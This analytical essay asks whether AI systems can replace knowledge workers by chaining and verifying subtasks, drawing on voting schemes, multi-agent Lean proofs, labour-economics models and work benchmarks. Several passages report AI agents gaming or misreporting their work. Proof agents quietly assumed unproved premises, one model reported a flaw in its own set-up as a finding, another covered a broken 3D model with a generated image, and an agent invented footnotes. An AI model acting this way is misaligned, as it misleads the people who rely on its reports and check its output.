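The evidence on computing power counts heavily against Yudkowsky. He guessed that a mind about as smart as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, but nearly all the progress in AI since 2012 has depended on far more computing power than that.

One commenter scored the debate differently, judging that the evidence clearly favoured Yudkowsky on the early arrival of AI and on very general architectures, and Hanson on computing power, heavy investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. The commenter also disputed the point about sharing, because developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything from the old ones.

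The most important of these points for the assembly view is that the architectures turned out to be general. Yudkowsky later said he had argued for this in the debate, but according to the retrospective, the text contains no clear statement of it. He did make a related prediction there, doubting that an AI could replace a person in a single job such as biology research without also being able to learn many other jobs. The models that now do research are general, although this doesn't show that a narrower one would have failed.

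### How small errors add up

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each step relies on the one before, and a model gets each step right 99% of the time. The chance that it gets all 100 right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 1,000 steps, the chance is less than one in 20,000.

One remedy is to have three copies of the model do every step and take the majority answer:

1. The chance that all three are right is 0.99³, or 97.03%.
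2. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.99² × 0.01, or 2.94%.
3. The majority is therefore right 99.97% of the time.
4. Over 100 steps, the chance of a perfect result rises to 0.9997¹⁰⁰, or about 97%.

This works only if the copies make their mistakes independently. If half of the mistakes are ones that every copy makes, the chance of a perfect result is about 60%, and adding more copies to the vote could barely improve it.

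Copies of one model can all make the same mistake because they learned from the same data and read the same instructions. If the statistics office announced its new definition of rent in a footnote that nobody included in the prompt, thirty copies would agree on the same misleading chart. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. Three copies may well give the same total for a column of figures, but they won't word a paragraph the same way.

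But the calculation assumes that nobody corrects mistakes and that a single one ruins the whole task. Human analysts often make mistakes and catch many of them later, for example when a total looks wrong. Whether a long piece of work succeeds therefore depends on how often errors occur and how easily someone can notice and fix them.

METR's measurements also suggest that errors do not simply build up at a steady rate. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it, then estimates the lengths at which an AI agent succeeds 50% and 80% of the time. Its first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, were about 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. If the agent had been equally likely to go wrong in every minute of work, its 80% length would have been about a third of its 50% length, or roughly an hour and a half. It was much shorter, so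 the agent must have failed a good many short tasks for reasons other than their length. Newer models can do much longer tasks, but an employer should still ask what success rate any such figure is based on.

### People who each saw a fragment

Before language models could do much of this work, Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested decomposition on people. It used the term *factored cognition* for a group solving a hard problem when each member sees only a small part of it. If this worked, it would be evidence that complex thinking consists of pieces that make sense separately.

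In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought described an experiment with short arguments, some valid and some not, for claims about film reviews. Each participant judged a single step without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. Participants picked out implausible steps in some of the arguments for false claims, but they often disagreed about whether a step was valid. Ought concluded that the method was still brittle, even for arguments of one to five steps.

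People might disagree about whether a review that calls a film "a triumph of marketing" means it as praise, because that depends on the rest of the review, which nobody judging the step could read. Someone could add a note that the reviewer was being sarcastic, but they would have to know that this step needed one. The analyst's institute would have the same problem if it asked one copy of a model whether a study was trustworthy and gave it only the abstract.

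The experiment is limited evidence against decomposition, because Ought thought that larger arguments, other kinds of evidence and better guidelines would improve the results. But it shows that cutting a task into smaller steps doesn't always make each step easier.

### A million steps without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) chose a puzzle in which each step needs very little context. In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Advanced language models working alone had managed five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

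The researchers used a separate call to a language model for each move. Each call received the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the resulting position, and the system passed both to the next call. The model therefore did not have to process a long record of earlier moves, which tends to make its answers less reliable.

For each step, the system kept asking for answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that it reaches a lead of k votes first is pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). The table uses p = 99.9%, which is close to the reliability the researchers found:

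| Lead required | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 votes | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The system solved the puzzle without error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. More advanced reasoning models would have cost more, and some small models were about as reliable as those models at single moves.

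However, the errors were not fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. This happened much more often with a program that tried to repair badly formatted answers. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, since both tended to mean the model's reasoning had gone wrong. One step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

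They also calculated that, for this kind of work, the cost of reaching the same reliability rises exponentially with the number of moves each call handles. This is because two long sequences are much less likely to match exactly than two single moves.

But the researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into steps. They distinguish *insight*, coming up with a plan, from *execution*, carrying it out, and they tested only execution. They acknowledge that an ordinary program could also solve the puzzle. The result shows that a language model can follow a known procedure for an extremely long time if something corrects its mistakes, but it provides little evidence about work that consists mostly of finding the procedure.

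Meyerson and colleagues also tried having some agents propose ways to split a problem in two and others vote on the proposals. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, although people have known good ways to divide up multiplication for centuries. They leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can break down this way.

### Two very long proofs

In 2026, much harder work also turned out to be divisible. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic released a complete version in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Dozens of copies of Claude wrote it in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

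The following month, Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups are mathematical descriptions of symmetry, and the classification lists all the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of every finite group. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

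In November, Anthropic repeated the Fermat project with a newer model and much less human direction. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers.

| | Fermat, September | Simple groups, October | Fermat, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 24 days | 28.7 hours |
| Length in Lean | 13 million lines | 43.1 million lines | a seventh of the September proof |
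| Plan at the start | a published proof to follow | 108 milestones and about 380 tasks | 60 statements, a one-sentence sketch and 47 proved lemmas |
| Direction during the work | occasional priorities from one researcher | mathematicians and engineers throughout | automatic reminders of the time left |

Mathematicians were dividing proofs for formalisation well before AI agents could do the work. The mathematician Terence Tao (2025) described a standard recipe in which volunteers write a "blueprint" that breaks hard theorems into small lemmas, or intermediate results. A volunteer can then prove one lemma without following the whole argument. The agents worked in much the same way.

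Most of the trouble came from combining the pieces. In Anthropic's early attempts, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after it moved to a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes the platform as a single tree of statements linked by proofs. Agents could see which statements were still unproved and which others depended on them. In the November run, the agents had only general-purpose tools, including a shared database where they claimed tasks and left notes.

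According to 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on the project, Axiom's agents also sometimes proved a slightly different statement from the one the project needed. They proved that a result held if an extra assumption was true. The reasoning was correct and Lean accepted it, but nobody had proved the assumption. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that relied on such assumptions.

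The project almost stalled on 13 October. Dozens of agents were still writing proofs, but that day they finished only one of the tasks the team was using to measure progress. The remaining problems were too large, and the agents couldn't tell how much of each one they had solved. Axiom broke the problems into smaller tasks and required agents to explain how the small proofs would combine into the result the project needed.

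### A checker for every piece

Lean is useful here because it stops errors from spreading. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code called the kernel checks every proof against basic logical axioms. Several versions of the kernel exist in different programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

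If agents had proved 29,500 theorems with 99% reliability and nobody had checked the proofs, about 300 would have been wrong, and every later theorem that relied on one of those would have been in doubt. With a checker, an agent finds out at once that a proof has failed and tries again, so the 300 mistakes lead only to about 300 extra attempts. Even an agent that usually failed could contribute if it sometimes succeeded and its attempts cost little to run.

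A precise statement also contains nearly all the context an agent needs. Someone can prove a lemma without knowing what the project will use it for. Ought's participants lacked the context they needed when they judged a step in an argument about a film.

But the kernel can't check whether a statement means what people think it means. After OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a program to confirm that the final statement matched the one in Lean's main library of mathematics. Comparing a short statement with a standard version is fairly easy, but there is no standard version of a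 good housing report to compare against.

### What people still directed

The agents had to work out many of the intermediate statements themselves. Excerpts that Anthropic published from Claude's reasoning show it doing the algebra to confirm that a statement about a curve was true. A separate Axiom project formalised a 7,654-page reference work on algebra and geometry. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company imposed a loose hierarchy in that project and the agents found tasks for themselves.

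The classification also involved some new mathematics. Agents found a counterexample to an assumption in a 1986 paper by John Walter, which left a gap in the published argument for a theorem that the classification needs. Axiom consulted two group theorists, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and a theory Solomon had proposed in 1976 supplied the main idea for a way round the gap. The agents completed it by stating and proving a new result. (Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter route that didn't need this result.) Getting round the gap was a departure from the plan, but people recognised where to look for help.

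People also chose the theorem and wrote the initial plan. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues published the blueprint they gave the agents, which draws on 139 papers and books. People decided that the tasks had become too large, and that agents must not assume what they were supposed to prove.

Anthropic's November run shows that some of this direction was temporary. No researcher steered the work, and the lead agent decided how to split it among the helpers. But the run's 60 statements already set out the route, and the 47 lemmas came from the September proof. The experiment is good evidence that a model can organise work once it has a detailed outline, but weaker evidence that a model could have produced the outline, though Levent Alpöge had no existing proof to follow when he proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help.

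Both sides of the larger dispute can find some support in these projects. As the assembly view holds, a large group of workers, each doing a bounded task, can produce something that none of them could easily have done alone. But the workers in the Fermat project were copies of one general-purpose model, and any of them could have taken on almost any piece. Someone who holds the single-capacity view can therefore say that the project split up the work but still relied on general intelligence in each worker.

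### Which work divides well

The same approach has worked outside mathematics. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a computer can run. They produced 100,000 lines of code without active human intervention, for about $20,000. The compiler could build the kernel of the Linux operating system. Compilers suit this approach because one can test them by compiling existing programs.

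Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar pattern in how agents cooperate. They work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but do worse as long-lived colleagues with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

Work therefore divides well when someone can say what each piece should produce without describing the whole project, and can check the result with less work than redoing it. A test of the finished product also helps, since pieces that are each correct may not fit together. The analyst's calculations and citations meet these conditions, but choosing a question does not, because nobody can write down in advance what a good choice would look like. Judging which studies to trust falls in between. A model can check a study's sample size separately, but whether the sample is large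 enough depends on the claim the report uses the study to support.

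## Whether automating every task in a job replaces the worker

Suppose the institute could specify and check every task in the analyst's job, and a machine could do each one. Whether the institute would still need an analyst depends on how the tasks make up the job. Economists usually begin with the task model, which treats a job as a set of separate tasks. In this model, an employer gives each task to whichever worker or machine can do it at the lowest cost, and the person in the job keeps whatever tasks are left.

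The simplest use of the model is to add up the tasks a machine could do. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) write in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that most studies of how AI will affect occupations rate each task separately, then combine the ratings into one figure for the occupation, called its exposure. If AI could do eight of the analyst's ten subtasks, the job would be 80% exposed. If exposure is instead measured by working time, and those eight subtasks take only 15 of the 30 working days in a six-week report, the figure is 50%.

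Adding up hours is a reasonable way to estimate how much work is left for people. Suppose the institute has ten analysts, and machines can do 24 of the 30 days of work that each report requires. Ten reports then need 60 days of human work, which two analysts can do in six weeks. The other eight could lose their jobs even though nobody's role had been fully automated. But if cheaper reports led clients to order five times as many, there would be enough work for all ten, so the share of work that machines can do doesn't predict job losses by itself.

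The sum is also valid only if the tasks are independent, and in the housing report they aren't. A badly chosen question reduces the value of a well-written draft, and passing work between a person and a machine takes time and effort.

### When the qualities of tasks multiply

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study jobs in which output depends on the quality of each task multiplied together. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The economist Michael Kremer used it in 1993 to describe production in which one bad component can ruin the whole product.

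Suppose machines do nine of the analyst's ten subtasks perfectly, scoring 1 for quality on each, but score only 0.1 on choosing the question. The average quality is 0.91, but the product is 0.1, which reflects how little a flawless report on a pointless question is worth. If the machines scored 0.91 on all ten subtasks, the average would be the same but the product would be 0.39.

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker has a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. To see how much this can matter, suppose that the quality of a subtask is d/(d + 1) when the analyst spends d days on it, and that machines do their subtasks perfectly. This formula and the figures that follow from it are made up for illustration:

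| Subtasks left to the analyst | Days on each | Quality of each | Quality of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 30 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Using a machine that is worse than the person at a subtask can still improve the whole job, because it frees the person's time for the other subtasks. If a machine with a quality of 0.7 takes over one of the ten subtasks, the analyst has three and a third days for each of the other nine. Their quality rises from 0.75 to 0.77, and the quality of the whole report rises from 0.056 to 0.066. Any machine better than about 0.6 would help. When the analyst has only two subtasks left, a machine has to reach 0.91 for handing one over to help. The simple task model compares the person and the machine one task at a time, so it does not account for how automating one task changes the gain from automating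 the next. Gans and Goldfarb also find that employers may have to automate several tasks together to gain anything, so adoption can come in jumps even while the machines improve smoothly.

Partial automation can raise pay in this model. Suppose a better analyst would improve the choice of question from 0.5 to 0.6. If the scores for the other nine subtasks multiply to 0.3, this improves the report by 0.03, but if machines have raised that product to 0.9, it improves the report by 0.09. The same improvement is then worth three times as much to the institute, which might pay more for an analyst who can make it. The analyst's share of the gain depends on how many other people could do the same.

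Automating the last task is different, because the analyst has no other task left to move to. Suppose a perfect report is worth $100,000 and no machine can choose a question. Without the analyst there is no report, so the analyst in the bottom row of the table is worth up to $97,000 to the institute. Now suppose a machine can choose questions with a quality of 0.9 and costs almost nothing to run. The analyst still chooses better, but adds at most $7,000. Pay could therefore rise as machines take over nine subtasks and then collapse when they become fairly good at the tenth, so rising wages are not good evidence that a job is safe.

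Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure figures overstate how many workers AI will displace when tasks depend on each other in this way. How far that applies to a particular job is an empirical question, and multiplying the quality of tasks together sometimes overstates how much they depend on each other. A report is still worth reading even if the machine is very bad at answering colleagues' questions about it. A colleague can also fix a bad citation later, though the choice of question can't be fixed once the report is out. Most jobs probably contain a few tasks whose quality multiplies the value of the others and many that only add to the total.

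### Why machines take over neighbouring steps together

Demirer and colleagues look at the order of steps in production and distinguish three ways of doing each step. A person can do it without AI. AI can do it while a person gives the instructions and checks the result, which they call augmentation. Or AI can do it and pass the result to the next step unchecked, which they call automation. A chain is a run of AI steps with one human check at the end.

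Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. The data scientist might do the first and last steps without AI and ask an AI to draft the report. The AI then also finds the data and builds the analysis, so one request covers three steps and the person checks only the draft.

Chaining saves checks, and this can outweigh a person's advantage at a particular step. Some invented numbers show how:

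1. Finding the data by hand takes the person 10 minutes.
2. If AI finds the data, the person needs 12 minutes to check it. The AI succeeds 90% of the time and tries again when it fails, so the checking takes 12 / 0.9, or about 13 minutes on average. Considered alone, this step should stay with the person.
3. Checking the draft report takes 30 minutes. If the AI gets the analysis and draft right 80% of the time, that comes to 30 / 0.8, or 37.5 minutes. Adding the 10 minutes for finding the data by hand makes 47.5.
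4. If the AI does all three steps, it succeeds 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time. The person still checks only the draft, which takes 30 / 0.72, or about 42 minutes.

The AI should therefore find the data, although the person does that step more efficiently. The best arrangement can also switch suddenly. If the AI found the data only 78% of the time, the person should do it, but at 80% the AI should. So a small improvement in a model may reorganise one workplace and change nothing in another.

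How much work a person can hand to AI at once depends on where the human steps fall. A teacher preparing a lecture can delegate the background reading, slides and examples as a block. A tutor uses the same skills, but between questions to the student, so there is little to delegate at once. The housing analyst's job looks more like the tutor's. AI might be suited to finding data, running the numbers, drafting and checking citations, but judging which studies to trust comes between finding data and running the numbers, and working out what the reader will doubt comes before drafting. If the analyst has to do both, the AI's work is split into three pieces with a check after each. If AI became reliable at both, it could do all six steps in one chain.

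Employers can also change which tasks make up each job. The model holds jobs and skills fixed in the short run, but in the long run, a firm that once paid several specialists, and lost time at each handoff between them, might hire a single, less skilled person to oversee a chain of automated tasks. The old roles would then disappear even though no machine had learned to do any of them completely.

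To test the model, Demirer and colleagues linked O*NET's lists of tasks to human ratings of what AI could do and to Anthropic's data on what people actually use its models for. They had a GPT model put each occupation's steps in order. They found the three patterns they expected:

- Steps that AI does tend to come one after another rather than being scattered.
- Among occupations with the same share of exposed steps, AI does fewer of them where they are more spread out.
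- AI is more likely to do a given kind of step in occupations where it also does the neighbouring steps.

The last comparison is the most useful because it involves similar steps in different jobs, which partly rules out the possibility that neighbouring steps are simply alike. But it is not an experiment, and people in some occupations may use AI for both a step and its neighbours because they are keener on AI. A language model also guessed the order of the steps, and a real analyst goes back and forth between them. Still, the results count against adding up exposed tasks without considering their position.

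The time saved by chaining depends on the final check catching earlier errors. But checking a fluent draft for errors in the data might mean repeating much of the work the chain was supposed to remove.

### Whole freelance projects

One way to test whether AI can combine steps is to give it a complete project. The Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already done for pay on the marketplace Upwork. They include animations, floor plans, product designs, audio editing and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, half took a professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours.

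An AI agent receives the client's brief and the input files. Three trained evaluators then compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. Each judges whether the agent's work satisfies the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The majority decides, and the headline score is the share of projects that pass.

| Result published | Best system | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
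| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July score was first given as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the evaluators could judge only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to Fable 5 before the rest had run. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives the score as 15.8%. The November score comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

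Some of the early rise came from better harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The first agents had an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised drafts until it approved one or the budget ran out. The models had improved too, since Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same July tests. Fable 5 had a larger budget, but mainly because it costs more to run.

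The fact that qualities multiply helps explain why the score stayed near zero and then climbed so fast. Suppose every project has ten parts, all of them must be good enough, and an agent is equally likely to succeed at each. Pass rates of 2.5%, 15.8% and 41.3% then correspond to success rates of 69%, 83% and 92% on each part. On this simplified account, agents were fairly good at the parts all along, but clients saw almost nothing usable until the agents were good at nearly all of them.

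Failures in the first round partly fit this picture. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the failed projects, missing or unfinished pieces in 35.7%, and inconsistencies between pieces in 14.8%, such as a house whose design differed from one view to the next. Someone checking each view separately might have accepted all of them.

A project's length was a poor guide to whether an agent would succeed, as the MIT FutureTech group also found for shorter text-based tasks. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a video game by playing it, both of which a professional does quickly.

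In *Import AI 464*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) takes the rise as a sign of what will happen to jobs. He accepts that people will find new tasks that machines can't yet do, but bets that AI will gain useful abilities faster than people find new advantages over it. He expects companies with very few people, or none, to take over parts of the economy. The later jump to 41.3% is what we would expect if AI were improving as fast as he predicts. It doesn't show how many new tasks will appear, since the projects in the index are fixed.

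The index also covers only part of a freelancer's job. Scale Labs left out projects that involve talking to the client, physical labour, or results that take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results. For the 240 projects in the index, somebody had already won the client, agreed on the price and turned a vague request into a brief. A freelancer who could do only these projects would need someone else to do that work.

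### Work at a research organisation

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's work, which is closer to the housing analyst's job. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October version of the test. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and designing research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

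The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) argue that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces if a person had submitted it. The score also doesn't mean that 65% of the job is done, because the models may have met the easier criteria, and someone would have to find the faults before fixing them.

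The faults were often in judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens (the units of text a model processes), so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do instead of correcting the set-up. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphics, but drew a chart so crowded that its point was lost, while a designer drew a simple one. Both models could do the individual operations, such as running the trials and plotting the data.

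Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for a first attempt and miss the most important results. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

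These are small tests at one organisation with demanding standards, and a single attempt without comments is a harsher test than most employees face. But feedback doesn't always fix a draft. In February, Epoch's Anson Ho had asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article and given it about forty comments over two rounds. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes the result as readable but so full of small errors that it was easier to start again. Ho gave even odds that AI would be able to write such an article by late 2028 or early 2029.

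Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the October tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. This is the process the assembly view describes, and it began with the most clearly defined task.

### High scores on self-contained tasks

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, covers far more occupations. It has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the American economy. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, and a typical one takes a person about seven hours. In one, an account manager prepares a quote for medical equipment. In another, a supervisor at a detective agency combines two investigators' notes into a report on an insurance claim. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and say which they prefer.

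By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro's work was as good as or better than professionals' on 74% of GDPval tasks, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). OpenAI has since moved to GDPval v2, which has longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the new version, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (November 2026).

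In the same month as the 74% result on GDPval, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%. Part of the gap is due to the kind of output, since GDPval tasks mostly require documents and spreadsheets, which AI systems handle better than animations and 3D models. The projects in the index are also longer, so one weak part is more likely to spoil the result.

Brand and Burnham argue that even perfect scores on either benchmark would not show that AI could do whole jobs. They give several reasons:

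- The AI gets one fixed instruction and returns one result. Employees ask what the client really wants, show a draft and change it.
- The instruction and its files contain everything needed and little else. Employees have to find the relevant files among many others.
- The task has no wider setting. A real quote has to fit the company's pricing policy, its other promises to the customer and its plans.

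Instead, they expect high scores to change what people do at work. Programmers with coding agents already spend less time writing code and more time planning, delegating and checking, and they expect other professions to follow. This agrees with both economic models, in which workers shift their time to whatever machines can't yet do.

Tests in messier settings support the point about files. AA-Briefcase consists of projects that would take weeks, with the information scattered across thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. When it appeared, the best model met every criterion on 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable work. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that emerged only from several sources together, and these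 omissions are harder for a manager to notice.

Counting partial credit also makes AI look closer to doing a job than it is. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a score of 77.4% with partial credit, but a pass rate of 45.9%, on a set of 122 professional workflows. The pass rate is more relevant to an employer who needs finished work.

### What the tasks leave out

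When AI does well on separate tasks but badly in the job as a whole, four things are usually missing: context, the choice of what to work on, judgment of quality, and responsibility.

Context is the easiest to supply, though only in part. The housing institute can give a model its old reports, its emails and the statistics office's announcements, but the model still has to notice that a footnote in one file affects a chart in another. Epoch gave models the background a new employee would have in its test, and they still fell short. Someone who has worked at the institute for five years also knows things nobody wrote down, such as which official at the statistics office answers the phone, but a new human analyst would lack this knowledge too.

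In nearly all benchmarks, people choose the AI's task. Commenting on what such tests leave out, the business scholar Ethan Mollick describes Claude Fable 5.2 as almost as good as human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but points out that in most jobs using a computer is only one task among many. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published on One Useful Thing, he recounts telling the model to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take up no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and settled on a newsletter that tells equipment sellers which park and water projects towns are planning. It then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. The experiment shows that AI can choose something to do, but whether it chose well depends on whether sales representatives will pay for the newsletter. That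 takes months to find out, as it does with the analyst's choice of question.

Judging quality may be the most serious gap, because it is most of what remains for people to do once subtasks are chained together. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge until it agreed with people about older models, then applied it to two new ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had covered up a malformed 3D model of a bathroom with an attractive picture from an image generator. Detecting this requires opening the model in the right software and looking at its shape. Agents were bad at this, which weakened both their work and the judge's evaluation of it. Still, AI judgment can help before it is reliable. The judge ranked the models in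 nearly the right order, and the critic agent in the harness improved their work.

People often confuse two parts of responsibility. One is the ability to notice that a published figure is wrong, tell readers, correct it and prevent it from happening again. The other is a position that the institute, its clients or the law give to someone, who can then lose a job or a court case. When Ho had an agent copy an article to Epoch's newsletter, the agent invented the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent them to more than ten thousand subscribers. Ho was watching and could have stopped it. With a more careful agent, Ho would have no reason to watch, but readers would still complain to Epoch rather than to the agent.

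### When "that is one more subtask" stops being testable

Defenders of the assembly view can answer, as they did about choosing the question, that finding context, judging drafts and correcting published mistakes are further subtasks. This answer has a fair record. Harnesses now include a critic, which does part of the judging, and agents search an organisation's files for themselves. Several times, an ability that looked like the missing ingredient has turned out to be an ordinary one that a better model had. In July, Clark reported that Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% with partial credit on a test of long computer tasks, where agents had trouble with conflicting information and changing requirements. By November, Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% by the same kind of measure on part of a revised version.

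Lengthening the list of tasks isn't necessarily an evasion either. Ho points out that people often don't know what will hold up a job until they reach it. Epoch prepares for podcast interviews by writing questions in advance. If AI wrote better ones, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the conversation, which nobody had thought of as a separate task while the host did both. Ho therefore distrusts forecasts based on describing a job as "just" some activity and predicting when AI will master it. He still expects AI to take over his own job eventually, after the hard part has changed several times.

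The answer can't be tested if the list can grow after every failure, because Replacement is then true by definition. A single vague entry, such as "notice whatever needs noticing", has the same effect because it covers every possible failure. An engineer also couldn't tell from such an entry what to build or when it was finished.

A defender can avoid this by committing to a list beforehand. The institute would write down the subtasks and the standard for each, let the system produce the next four reports, and record every time a person had to step in. If a person stepped in because a listed subtask fell below its standard, the machine isn't yet good enough at that subtask. If every listed subtask met its standard and the report still failed, the list was incomplete, and the defender should count that as a failed prediction before adding anything to the list. The defender can then test the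 revised list's prediction on the next four reports.

The two views predict different results over several rounds. If a role is a large but manageable collection of subtasks, the additions should become fewer and narrower, and a list drawn up for housing reports should still work when the institute moves on to transport. If the analyst was supplying a general capacity to see what each situation requires, new kinds of omission should keep appearing whenever the work changes, until the institute installs a system that has that capacity. People who believe in the capacity should also say in advance which failures they expect, because no result could refute the claim that something will always be missing, just as none could refute the reply that each omission is one more subtask.

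The record should list separately any intervention that is required regardless of what the system can do. If the director insists that a person sign every report, only the director, the clients or a change in the law can remove that entry, however much the system improves. The institute would still employ somebody, perhaps for an hour a week, but it would be misleading to count that hour as a subtask that engineers had failed to automate or as evidence that the machine lacked general intelligence.

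## Learning unfamiliar tasks, and whether AI has crossed a threshold

The institute's list of subtasks, however carefully made, includes only those that somebody thought of beforehand. The institute also needs to know how a system will handle subtasks that nobody listed. High scores on the listed subtasks are poor evidence of this, because a system can score well without being good at learning.

### Buying skill with data

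In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like on a task they know in advance, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying more training data. He imagined a program that stores situations from a video game along with the right move for each. In a new situation, it copies the move from the most similar stored one. The program barely generalises, but with enough stored situations it could play any video game well.

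OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people, who can get it only by learning. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks. The definition uses three quantities, each measured relative to the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough:

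- *Priors* are how much of that solution the system already contains before it starts learning the task.
- *Experience* is how much relevant information, new to the system, it receives while learning. Information that the system fails to absorb counts again when it comes up again.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is how much of the solution is still missing, given what the system started with and the simplest program that would have handled the training cases. It is zero if that simple program also handles the test cases.

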